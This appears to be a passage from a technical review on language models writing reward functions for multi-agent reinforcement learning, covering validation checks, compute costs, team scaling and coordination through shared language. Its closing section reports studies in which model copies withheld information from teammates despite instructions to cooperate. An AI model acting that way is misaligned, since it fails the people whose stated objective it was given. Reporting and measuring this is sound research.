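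| Plan | Soups | Collisions | Useful handovers | Task reward plus A | Task reward plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate soups | 5 | 1 | 0 | **98** | 100 |
| Relay | 5 | 8 | 15 | 84 | **130** |

Program A favours separate soups and program B favours the relay. The task reward is 100 either way, so it doesn't show which is better. Neither program is faulty, since separate work may be better if one cook is likely to break down, while a relay may be better if only one of them can cook well. The user has to say which kind of cooperation the kitchen needs.

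Su and colleagues leave open how much a generated reward changes when somebody rephrases the instruction. The nearest evidence comes from language models that score behaviour rather than write code. *Motif* (2023) turned a language model's preferences between events in the computer game NetHack into a reward for an agent. In a complex task, rewording the prompt without substantially changing its meaning led to very different behaviour. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models scoring recorded robot behaviour could give contradictory scores when the instruction was paraphrased. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced but did not eliminate the contradictions, and required more queries. Training the models to score consistently also helped substantially, without extra queries afterwards.

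A similar experiment on reward programs would be harder to interpret because a model can write very different programs from the same prompt. On the key-and-door task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points when only the program that Haiku 4.5 wrote changed. Researchers would therefore need several programs for each paraphrase to separate the effect of the wording from this variation. For teams, they would also need to compare how the agents behave, since two programs with different code may reward the same plan.

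### What each defence can catch

The table gives a rough comparison of the main defences.

| Defence | Program does not run | Wrong variable | Wrong behaviour | Vague instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | Yes | Only if it causes an error | No | No |
| Bounded template | Mostly prevents it | Mostly prevents it | Limits it | No |
| Second model as critic | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Can ask for clarification |
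| Correcting one requirement at a time | Yes | If the requirement then fails | If it violates a stated requirement | No |
| Trial training | Yes | If performance suffers | If there is a trusted measure | No |
| Human approval | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the person notices |

Bounded templates restrict what the model can write. The five weights in Keddouri and colleagues' experiments, for example, prevented the model from giving a penalty the wrong sign, but it could still balance the features poorly. A template's components can also cause problems. M3HF's template for staying close to an object, for instance, could encourage hoarding.

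Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, combine a critic with separate tests of each requirement. They call their method ERFSL. Their task involves several vehicles that collect data from sensors, and a shorter account by Xie, Xu and colleagues, *ERFSL*, describes them as underwater vehicles. The vehicles must avoid collisions, stay inside the border, reach the sensors before their data overflows and save energy. ERFSL works as follows:

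1. The user states each requirement in numbers where possible, such as zero collisions.
2. A language model writes a separate reward component for each requirement.
3. The software tests each component in training, and a language model reads the log and answers whether the vehicles met the requirement.
4. If they did not, a critic, also a language model, lists possible causes, checks the simulator's code and rewrites that component.
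5. Once the components work, the language model adjusts their weights, based on a written summary of the training results.

If the simulator doesn't provide a quantity that a component needs, the model may flag the missing variable for the user to supply. This is safer than silently inventing one.

The critic needed only one round of feedback to correct each component. Xie and colleagues also planted an error by changing the penalty for collisions into a reward, and the critic found it. A version of Eureka that received the whole reward function changed only the weights, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors. Changing the weight of a component with the wrong sign can make the error less harmful but doesn't correct it.

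Mistakes in the weights were easier to repair. When Xie and colleagues made the energy penalty 500 times too large, GPT-4o needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements, and the smaller GPT-4o mini needed 8.6. These figures come from five repetitions on a single task, and the planted sign error is one example, so neither result shows how reliable the critic would be elsewhere.

Testing requirements separately can also miss conflicts between them. For example, vehicles that never move avoid collisions and use little energy, but collect no data. The requirements must be explicit before the process starts. ERFSL includes a prompt for finding unclear or missing information in the description, but the user still has to decide what "cooperate" means and how to measure it.

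Warning the model about common faults may be almost as useful as correcting them later. When Wang and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 only the training results on KeyCorridor and asked for a better reward, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time. Adding a general list of common faults raised this to 70.7%, and adding a diagnosis of the specific reward program raised it to 86.7%, though the difference between those two results could be due to chance. When the first prompt already included such warnings and complete documentation, revising the reward brought no statistically reliable improvement in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks.

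Reward searches and LLM-ALSO's validation gate use trial training to test what agents learn from a reward. But trials are usually much shorter than the final training. Field and colleagues tested rewards for 150 million steps and trained the final policy for 8 billion, more than 50 times as long. An exploit that takes agents longer than the trial to discover would go unnoticed until the final run.

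A person can approve a generated reward more easily when the code is short. The best generated rewards in Field and colleagues' study had 24 to 43 lines and used 5 to 12 simulator variables, while the human-written reward had 111 lines and used 66. Field and colleagues did not test whether people found more faults in the shorter programs. Somebody could read every line of the onion program and still overlook the incentive to hoard, so the reviewer also needs to watch the trained team.

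### Checking a reward without a task reward

The strongest defence against a wrong generated reward is to compare the trained team's results with a trusted task reward. This makes the case for replacing hand-written rewards partly circular, because people who already have a number that defines success have specified the objective by hand, and the language model only helps the agents achieve it. Objectives such as "help each other when stuck" have no such number, so this check is unavailable where language is most needed.

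This is less of a problem when success is easy to recognise but hard to achieve. One line of code can count soups, but a shaping reward that teaches two cooks to make them may take weeks to design. A language model can save most of that design work, even when a person writes the task reward.

Checks can also do harm when they assume a measure of success that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues' software warned the language model of possible reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. Two simulated tasks, running and hopping, had no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero. Average rewards in the thousands therefore triggered the warning in every round, and the model removed useful parts of its reward. Replacing the test with one based on trends in the return stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve performance.

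One possible check is to ask people which of two teams they prefer. Su and colleagues' objection about human labour is weaker here, because checking a finished reward needs far fewer comparisons than learning one. If two teams were equally good, a person watching 20 pairs of videos would prefer the new team in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. Comparing dozens of programs this way would still be slow, and a video may not show why an agent failed to help.

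People can also label individual episodes as successes or failures. CARD's preference test uses labels from the simulator, but a person could watch the same recordings and judge whether the robots helped each other. This doesn't require a formula for helping, because people can often recognise behaviour that they can't define precisely. But the labels cover only recorded behaviour, so if none of the recorded cooks hoards onions, they can't show that a new reward encourages hoarding. Somebody would have to label new episodes after each training run.

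A third possibility is a formal specification, which states conditions that software can check. For example, "no cook may hold an onion for more than 30 steps while a pot needs one" would catch the hoarding cook. Su and colleagues suggest formal verifiers as a defence against unsafe rewards but do not test them. A specification can express limits that a single reward can't, but somebody still has to think of the behaviour to forbid and write the rule. If a language model writes the specification from the same vague instruction, the specification may repeat the reward's mistake.

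A language model could also judge the behaviour itself, as in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues. It would evaluate what the agents did rather than what the code was meant to do, so it might detect the hoarding. But it may rank behaviour wrongly, change its answer when the instruction is paraphrased, or misinterpret the task in the same way as the reward writer. Researchers would therefore need to check its judgements against human labels on at least a sample of episodes.

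## Computing cost and the number of agents

Trial training catches many faulty rewards, but it also uses the most computation in most reward searches. The computation needed to query the language model grows with the number of reward programs the search writes, and the computation needed for trial training grows with the number it tests. Calculating the rewards during training takes more computation as the number of training steps rises and, usually, as the number of agents rises.

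### Tokens and queries

Providers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In their study of CARD, Sun and colleagues counted the input and output tokens that four methods used per manipulation task.

| Method | Queries per task | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 1 | 1,724 |
| L2R | 2 | 2,311 |
| CARD | 3 | 14,182 |
| Eureka | 96 | 662,883 |

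Eureka used about 47 times as many tokens as CARD, mainly because it made 32 times as many queries. The figures for CARD and Eureka come from one run each, and the Text2Reward figure leaves out any revisions after human comments.

Searches in which an agent reads code and recordings use far more language model calls and tokens. In its SMAX search, GARDEN made 155 calls and used 15.0 million input tokens. The two simpler searches that Urgun ran for comparison made 18 calls each and used 3.3 and 3.5 million input tokens. Each of the three searches produced six programs, so GARDEN made about 26 calls per program and the others made three. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, GARDEN's input would cost $45 and the others' about $10 each. Urgun does not report output tokens, which would add to these costs.

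### Training runs

Li and colleagues state that training takes more computing time than any other part of a reward search. In their experiments, the average time to train and evaluate a policy ranged from 9 to 134 minutes across tasks. The ten two-handed robot tasks averaged about an hour. A search with 128 programs therefore needs about 128 hours of training and evaluation for each of these tasks, although several policies can train at once.

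Extra queries can be worthwhile if they reduce this training. On the two-handed tasks, ARBO used 176,961 input and 21,671 output tokens per program, compared with Eureka's 3,919 and 3,511. But ARBO's average success rate after 64 programs was already higher than any other method's after 128. Stopping ARBO at 64 programs would use about 12 million more tokens than a full Eureka search and save roughly 64 hours of training. The extra queries are less worthwhile for a single traffic junction, where training takes nine minutes and simpler searches do about as well.

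Many training runs contribute little to a search. Li and colleagues examined 684 programs from a tree search on seven two-handed tasks and found that 77% neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt.

CARD needs at most three training runs per task. Eureka writes 96 programs. About 80 of them would run, given the failure rate Sun and colleagues measured.

A search for a team can multiply the training further by testing every program in several scenarios. GARDEN's protocol gives the following count for each search:

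- 6 programs × 3 development scenarios = 18 assessments
- 6 sessions × up to 2 trial runs = up to 12 trial runs

The search for a program takes at most 30 runs of 4,997,120 steps each, or about 150 million steps in total. The number of runs can be lower because the software reuses a trial run that exactly matches an assessment. Three more runs train teams on the built-in reward for comparison. Testing the chosen program on the hidden scenarios took another 20 runs.

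### A query at every step

Reward programs are popular partly because they take little compute. According to Su and colleagues, a simple reward function takes microseconds to evaluate. At 10 microseconds per step, computing the reward for a training run of 5 million steps takes 50 seconds.

Using a language model to judge every step is much more expensive. Su and colleagues estimate that one GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents. The table uses the lower end of both ranges and assumes that calls run one at a time.

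| When the model answers | Queries in 5 million steps | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times, to write and revise a program | 3 | 3 seconds | $0.03 |
| Once per 100-step episode | 50,000 | 14 hours | $500 |
| At every step | 5 million | 58 days | $50,000 |
| At every step, for each of 10 agents | 50 million | 1.6 years | $500,000 |

At the upper end of both ranges, one query per step would take 1.6 years and cost $500,000, even without separate judgements for each agent.

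GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its price and speed are a poor guide to those of current models. But even at a much lower price, such as a hundredth of a cent per query, one training run would cost $500, and a search with 30 runs would cost $15,000.

Waiting time is easier to reduce than cost. SMAX training in GARDEN ran 128 copies of the game at once, so 5 million steps took only about 39,000 rounds. If the language model could answer all 128 queries in a round within one second, the waiting time would fall from 58 days to about 11 hours. The number of queries, and therefore the cost, would stay the same.

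One query per episode can be practical with a small model, although Su and colleagues also call this prohibitive. The small model that Keddouri and colleagues used to set reward weights responded in about 200 milliseconds. Over 100,000 episodes, that adds less than six hours of waiting, with no fee per query if the model runs on the researchers' own computer.

### Making queries cheaper

Su and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the cost of queries, without measuring how much any of them saves.

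Amortisation means spreading the computation used to find a reward over many uses of it. GARDEN's chosen SMAX program trained 20 teams in the hidden battles, so the search used 0.75 million input tokens per team, and each further team would lower this figure. Reuse also saves training. If Urgun had searched separately for each hidden battle, with the same number of programs and trial runs, each search could have needed 18 training runs.

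Distillation uses the language model's answers to train a much smaller model, which supplies the reward. Lin and colleagues' scoring model works this way. Suppose a language model ranks 10,000 pairs of states four times each. At one cent per query, the 40,000 rankings cost $400, compared with $50,000 for a query at every step. The small model can then score any number of training runs. However, its accuracy depends on the examples it learned from. If the agents later discover behaviour that none of the 10,000 pairs contains, the small model may score it inaccurately.

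Small local models are a third way to save money, and they suit narrow questions better than open-ended design. SMALL, for example, uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge whether an agent is breaking a rule. Writing rewards is harder, and when Li and colleagues ran ARBO with a compressed 32-billion-parameter model on their own hardware, it performed poorly, particularly on manipulation. A hosted model without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no improvement. A cheap model can therefore raise the total cost of a reward search, because every poor program it writes still needs a training run.

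### Reusing parts of a reward

Su and colleagues' remaining suggestion is to store reward components and reuse them for similar objectives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, tested a limited version of this idea on single-agent robot tasks. Their method keeps a pool of reward modules, each a short function for one aspect of the task, such as closing the distance to an object. It works as follows:

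1. A language model analyses the task and writes three versions of the pool, with four to six modules each.
2. For each version, the software selects up to five modules, adds them together with weights, and trains a policy on the result.
3. Modules from the successful versions go into a common pool. If every version does much worse than the best result so far, the method returns to the previous pool.
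4. The language model reads the training results and adds, removes or rewrites modules for the next round.

The weights combine the language model's assessment of each module with the correlation between the module's reward and the task score during training. This correlation can be misleading, because a module that rewards something the robot does only after succeeding will track the score closely without having helped the robot learn.

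Liu and colleagues report scores 25.2% above the best earlier method on seven tasks they class as locomotion and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks. Their method ran three searches of nine rounds with three versions each, for a total of 81 training runs, about the same as Eureka's 80. They do not report token use.

The 25.2% also depends heavily on the cabinet task that inflated earlier normalised averages. With the published reference scores for that task, the other six tasks average roughly 1.5 to 1.6 for all three methods. The pool did help in a separate test on three tasks, where the method without the pool reached 73.2% of the full method's performance.

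The modules carry over between rounds but not between tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a collision module written for a warehouse would save any work in a hospital.

### The largest teams

In 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that current demonstrations involved 2 to 10 agents, but two studies from 2025 had already used more. The table lists the largest team in several of the experiments on generated rewards.

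| Experiment | Task | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive-aware search | Cooking | 2 |
| M3HF | Cooking | 3 |
| LLM-ALSO | Collecting food | 3 |
| Reward weights revised during training | Covering landmarks | 3 |
| Rankings from each agent's viewpoint | Rolling a ball with pistons | 5 |
| GARDEN | Combat | 10 |
| ARBO | Traffic signals | 16 |
| LAMARL | Forming shapes | 30 simulated, 8 physical |
| PCRD | Truck platooning | 100 simulated |

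The table leaves out the call schedule for 2,100 mothers in India, who were not learning agents.

Most of the teams are small, although MAPPO can train larger ones. Yu and colleagues used it to train 27 agents for a StarCraft battle. The two largest teams in the table had tasks in which each agent mainly affects those near it. A LAMARL robot has to avoid its neighbours, and a truck can join a platoon only with others on the same road at about the same time. A team of thirty agents that all had to act together could be much harder to train.

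### Describing a larger team

A short description can be enough for a large team if every agent follows the same rule. LAMARL's reward function checks the same three conditions for each robot in a team of 8 or 30. Each robot observes at most its six nearest neighbours and 80 cells of the shape, so its observation always contains 190 numbers. When Zhu and colleagues moved from 30 simulated robots to 8 physical ones, they changed only the team size and the collision and sensing distances.

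The language model wrote the reward and the prior policy, but Zhu and colleagues set these values by hand. They also had to check that the shape was large enough, because n robots with collision radius r need an area of at least 4nr², which is 1.2 square metres for thirty simulated robots with a radius of 0.1 metres.

A team needs a longer description when its members have different jobs. Ten robots with ten separate jobs need ten instructions and form 45 pairs that might have to work together. Fifty such robots form 1,225 pairs. The person writing the description can let the language model infer most of these relationships from the simulator's code, but then has more guesses to check.

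### Running the program

A reward program that checks every pair of agents for collisions at each step also runs more slowly as the number of pairs grows. If each check takes a microsecond, the checks over 5 million steps take less than four minutes for 10 agents, about seven hours for 100 and about 29 days for 1,000.

If each agent checks only its six nearest neighbours, 1,000 agents need 6,000 checks per step instead of 499,500, and the total computing time falls to about eight hours, plus the time needed to find the neighbours. Graphics processors can also run many checks at once. An inefficient program could pass every test on a small team but become the slowest part of training on a large one, so the trial should include a team of the intended size.

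### Credit in a large team

Shorter descriptions and faster programs don't help an agent work out what it contributed to a shared result. Suppose a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions, which vary independently and by the same amount. Each agent accounts for half of the variation in the score in a team of two, but only 1% in a team of 100. An agent that learns only from the score then has noise from 99 teammates instead of one, so it needs about 99 times as many episodes to estimate the effect of its own actions equally precisely. Central value networks such as those in MAPPO and QMIX reduce this noise, but they have to learn which agents matter.

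A reward program that calculates a separate value for each agent can avoid the problem if it can measure each agent's contribution locally. In ARBO's traffic tasks, each junction's learner receives only its own part of the reward. LAMARL also limits the input to the critic, the value network in its learning algorithm, MADDPG. The critic normally receives information about the whole team, but Zhu and colleagues gave it only one robot's observation and action because they considered this necessary for large teams.

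This works for forming shapes because each robot can see most of what its reward depends on. It would work less well for the two cooks, because a critic that saw only the first cook's observation and action could not tell whether the second cook was about to use the onion. PCRD shows that a single team reward can still be useful with 100 trucks, so individual rewards are not always necessary. But it doesn't show how well a team reward would work if every truck's success depended on all the others.

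### Does the design effort stay constant?

Su and colleagues predict that design effort will stay constant for a fixed prompt, and that the effort of writing rewards by hand will grow at least in proportion to the size of the team. Zhu and colleagues' comparison gives a reason to doubt the second prediction. Their hand-written reward for 30 robots checks three conditions for each robot, as the generated one does. It would still have three for 300 robots, because engineers can write a loop over the agents as easily as a language model can.

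The balance between objectives is harder to keep constant as the number of agents grows. Su and colleagues argue that "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" applies equally to 2 agents or 20. That is true of the instruction, but fixed reward weights may not preserve the same balance. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per delivered box and subtracts 2 per collision. In the same warehouse, deliveries grow with the number of robots, but collisions grow with the number of pairs, so the penalties grow faster than the points for deliveries.

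| Robots | Boxes delivered | Pairs | Collisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 200 | 190 | 190 | −180 |

Under this penalty, a team of twenty robots would earn more reward by standing still. An engineer could choose a smaller penalty, and so could a language model if its prompt included the team size. Somebody would have to test the new reward either way.

Testing also tends to take longer with more agents. In Li and colleagues' traffic experiments, training on one program took 9 minutes for a single junction, 22 minutes for a corridor of eight signals and 61 minutes for a grid of 16. The road layouts and traffic also differed, so the number of agents explains only part of the increase.

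GARDEN's SMAX program worked without redesign when the team grew from at most eight units to ten, a modest increase. An experiment with 50 or 100 agents would be a much stronger test of Su and colleagues' prediction, especially if it compared the generated program with a hand-written one that also loops over the agents.

### Dividing the team into groups

For hundreds or thousands of agents, Su and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a hierarchy in which a language model sets high-level objectives and smaller groups coordinate locally. Urgun cites a 2026 method by Bai and colleagues in which a language model gives high-level guidance to hierarchical learners.

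Dividing agents into groups reduces the number of pairs. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, while ten groups of ten have 450 pairs within the groups and 45 pairs of groups. The language model can also run less often than the agents act. If it sets the goals for all ten groups in one query every 100 steps, a run of 5 million steps needs 50,000 queries, which cost $500 at one cent each.

But each group needs its own reward, and the rewards have to fit together. Suppose one group of warehouse robots brings boxes to a counter and another packs them. If the first group earns a point for every box it puts on the counter, it can keep earning points by piling up boxes faster than the second group can pack them. Rewarding both groups only for packed boxes removes this incentive, but the first group then has to learn from a delayed result that depends partly on the second. The hierarchy shrinks the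 problem of assigning credit from 100 agents to ten groups but doesn't remove it.

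## Coordinating through shared language without a numerical reward

When a language model sets goals for groups of agents, the agents in each group still learn from a numerical reward. Su and colleagues also imagine coordination without one, a vision they call speculative. In the medium term, they expect agents to describe their intentions and negotiate in ordinary language while a language model proposes who does what. In the long term, agents with "aligned world models" would anticipate each other's actions without any messages, as experienced human teams do.

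The hypothesis is that agents that understand a goal in the same way will choose compatible actions, even though no explicit reward trains them to do so. But coordination also requires each agent to predict what its partners will do and to have a reason to pursue the team's goal rather than its own.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle and can pass only if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Each cell gives robot A's payoff and then robot B's.

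| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Keeping left and keeping right are equally good conventions, and both are Nash equilibria. The instruction "get past each other quickly" describes the goal correctly but doesn't favour either side. If the robots choose at random, they pass half the time and average 5 points. Adding "keep left" to the description that both robots read solves the problem without changing the payoffs.

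People can often coordinate without such a rule. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, options that stand out to everyone for reasons the payoffs don't capture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if their numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

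A focal point helps only if the same option stands out to both sides. If robot A keeps left with probability p and robot B with probability q, they pass with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If both agents keep left 90% of the time, they pass each other 82% of the time. If A keeps left 90% of the time and B only 10%, they pass 18% of the time, compared with 50% if each chose a side by tossing a coin.

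Now suppose the aisle is cluttered. Each robot has its own reward and can either help clear the aisle or continue its own deliveries.

| | B clears | B delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **A clears** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A delivers** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B clears, A earns 5 points by delivering and 3 by clearing. If B delivers, A earns 1 by delivering and 0 by clearing. A therefore always earns more by delivering, and the same is true for B, so both deliver and earn 1 point. Even complete agreement on what "keep the aisle clear" means doesn't remove each robot's incentive to leave the work to the other.

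If each robot were rewarded with the team's total, clearing would be the better choice for A whatever B does. A would receive 6 for clearing and 5 for delivering if B clears, and 5 for clearing and 2 for delivering if B delivers. This is the shared reward of a cooperative game. Instructing language-model agents to maximise the team's total could have the same effect, provided they follow the instruction.

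### Choosing a convention with an instruction

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) still trained agents with a game's reward, but used an instruction to choose between equally good conventions. One of their games, Say-Select, has two players, Alice and Bob, and five balls worth +1 or −1 each. Only Alice can see the values. She says a number, and Bob picks up a ball or quits. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1. Alice and Bob can earn a perfect score with many private codes, but a person would expect Bob to pick up the ball that Alice names.

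Their method, instructRL, works as follows in its Q-learning version:

1. A person writes an instruction for Bob, such as "I should select the same number as my partner".
2. Software describes Alice's latest choice in words.
3. A language model estimates how likely each of Bob's actions is, given the instruction and the description.
4. During training, apart from occasional random exploration, Bob takes the action with the highest value of

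Q + λ log p

Q is the action's estimated value, learned from the game's rewards; p is the language model's probability for the action; and λ sets the influence of the instruction.

Suppose Alice says 3, and Bob estimates the same value for balls 3 and 4. The language model gives ball 3 a probability of 0.8 and ball 4 a probability of 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the second term is −0.06 for ball 3 and −0.58 for ball 4, so Bob picks up ball 3. But if his estimate for ball 4 were one point higher, he would pick up ball 4 despite the instruction.

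The PPO version instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = −log π(a) × A + λ KL(π ‖ p)

Here π is the agent's policy, A measures how much better action a turned out than expected, and KL measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the language model's.

In Say-Select, Alice and Bob learned the intuitive convention in all ten training runs. The 6-billion-parameter language model could not determine when Bob should quit, so he learned this from the reward.

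Hu and Sadigh then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. A player can give a hint about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. One common convention uses colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to save, and another does the reverse. Agents trained with an instruction for either convention scored about 24 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, as did ordinary agents.

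Ten people also played with the Q-learning agents. They averaged 9.8 points with an ordinary agent and 7.8 with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen. When they had read the instruction, they averaged 18.7. So training with an instruction made the agent a better partner for people only when they knew the instruction too.

Adding the language model's preferences to an agent that had already finished training lowered the agent's score with copies of itself and improved its score with instructed partners only a little.

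### Tying messages to human language

Agents can also learn to send each other messages, but a code learned only from reward usually means nothing to people or to agents outside the team. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, address this with a method called LangGround. Language-model agents first perform the task together, and software records what they observe, do and write. A second team then learns by reinforcement learning to exchange vectors. Its training loss is

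total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ Σ [1 − cos(c, h)]

The vector c is an agent's message, and the vector h represents what a language-model agent wrote in the same situation. The penalty is 0.1 when the cosine between them is 0.9, meaning they point in nearly the same direction, and rises to 0.8 when the cosine is 0.2. The task reward still determines which actions the agents learn and also influences their messages.

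Li and colleagues tested whether the trained agents could work with a language-model agent they had never encountered. In Predator Prey, agents search a grid for prey, and in the search-and-rescue task they have different roles. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better. Each mixed team has two trained agents and one language-model agent.

| Team | Predator Prey, one-cell vision | Predator Prey, own cell only | Search and rescue |
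|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Language-model agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Mixed, LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Mixed, messages not tied to language | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Mixed, no messages | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround produced the fastest mixed teams in Predator Prey, but in search and rescue, the mixed team whose messages were not tied to language was faster. Each average covers only 24 episodes, and the results varied widely. The team made up of language-model agents was the fastest in search and rescue even though it was not trained on the task reward, which is some evidence that agents can coordinate through language alone.

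Other methods also use rewards to train agents to communicate in something close to human language. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun et al., 2025) trains agents to describe what they observe and to interpret descriptions from others. These agents adapted better to new partners than agents that invented their own code. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* compresses messages into a few symbols, links these to human concepts and trains the agents to use them consistently. Agents can also develop a common code without human language. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin et al., 2021), they did so by sending compressed versions of their observations.

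### Periodic instructions in a wildfire

A language model can also intervene directly while agents learn. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) trained three simulated aeroplanes to fight a wildfire with PPO. A language model turned instructions into target locations, and software steered the planes there for up to 300 steps, overriding their own policy. PPO learned from these steps as well as from the planes' own actions.

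The instructions came from one of two controllers. The rule-based controller filled in a template that told planes to go to the nearest fire. The natural-language controller used a language model to write a strategy, imitating a human commander. The table shows averages over ten trials.

| Controller | Mediator | Total reward | Reward for extinguishing trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 | 1.2 |
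| Rule-based | Pharia 7B | 438 | 13.8 |
| Natural-language | Pharia 7B | 372 | 5.9 |
| Rule-based | Llama 3.1 8B | 376 | 15.8 |
| Natural-language | Llama 3.1 8B | 331 | 6.7 |

Both controllers helped, but the simple rule did better on both measures with both models. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports a stronger effect for the natural-language controller. The mediator typically steered for about 200 of every 300 steps, so some of the improvement probably came from its steering rather than from what the planes learned.

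Siedler and Gemp also relied on reward engineering. They raised the maximum reward for extinguishing a tree from 5 to 1,000 and lowered several other rewards by hand. The instructions helped the planes earn the modified reward faster.

### Language-model agents without task training

The closest tests of the hypothesis use language models that read a description of the task and act without further training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) pairs models that have never worked together. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

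Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob interprets the light as Alice intended with probability p, and always guesses, signalling earns

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 5 only if p is above 75%. Without an agreed code, Alice should therefore accept the penalty for removing the wall. In one recorded episode, Gemini 3 Pro instead switched the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Both had received the same description, and each treated its own interpretation as the usual one.

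Several models also played differently when Hayler and colleagues translated the description into German or replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", although the payoffs stayed the same. The models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. Newer models did not consistently do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

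As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose giving all the agents a coordination-friendly definition, a set of general written principles. With these principles, the models consistently took the safe 5 points. Shared language can therefore help, but the agents needed a shared description of how to coordinate as well as of the game.

Focal points produced better results. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions that had no correct answer. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If eight out of ten players choose left and two choose right, this is

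(8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.64

When asked to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on one set of questions and clearly worse on another that depended more on cultural associations. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote elaborate justifications before choosing the first option in a randomly ordered list.

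### When agents must differ or share

Coordination sometimes requires agents to do different things, such as one robot waiting while another passes. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games without communication. Each model was given the payoffs and told that its partner was a copy of itself. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 marking the joint payoff of the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

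In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. In the robots' version of the game, a score of 0.5 would mean a joint payoff of 4, halfway between 2 and 6. Copies have a reason to cooperate that other agents lack, because if both are certain to choose the same action, they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. This reasoning depends on how closely their choices match and doesn't require a shared goal. Sinishaw and colleagues told each copy to maximise its own reward.

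The same similarity became a disadvantage in games where the players had to choose different actions. Several smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better in two-player games overall, but Sinishaw and colleagues left them out of the larger games because of the cost. In the larger games, two teams of two or three agents each played under shared payoffs. The best score in the coordination game was 0.13 with two actions, and the two models that achieved it scored below 0 with three.

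Messages can help when cooperation is worthwhile but risky. In a Stag Hunt, two players earn the most by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone earns less than one who takes the safe option. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that brief, non-binding messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. A player who expects its partner to cooperate earns the most by cooperating too. A promise to clear the aisle would be less reliable in the robots' Prisoner's Dilemma, because a robot that breaks it still earns 5 points instead of 3.

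Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested an easier case in which agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information held by the others. The researchers instructed the copies to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. They also ran versions in which software either made all the requests or answered them all truthfully. The table shows results as a share of the best achievable.

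| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When answers were guaranteed, o3 completed nearly all the possible tasks, so it could do the work, but it did badly when it had to decide whether to share information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when the agents did everything. The automatic requests may have been harder for it to handle.

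More explicit instructions to request, send and submit information roughly doubled the results of models that struggled with the task itself. For models that withheld information despite the stated objective, a small numerical bonus for sharing worked better than more explicit instructions.

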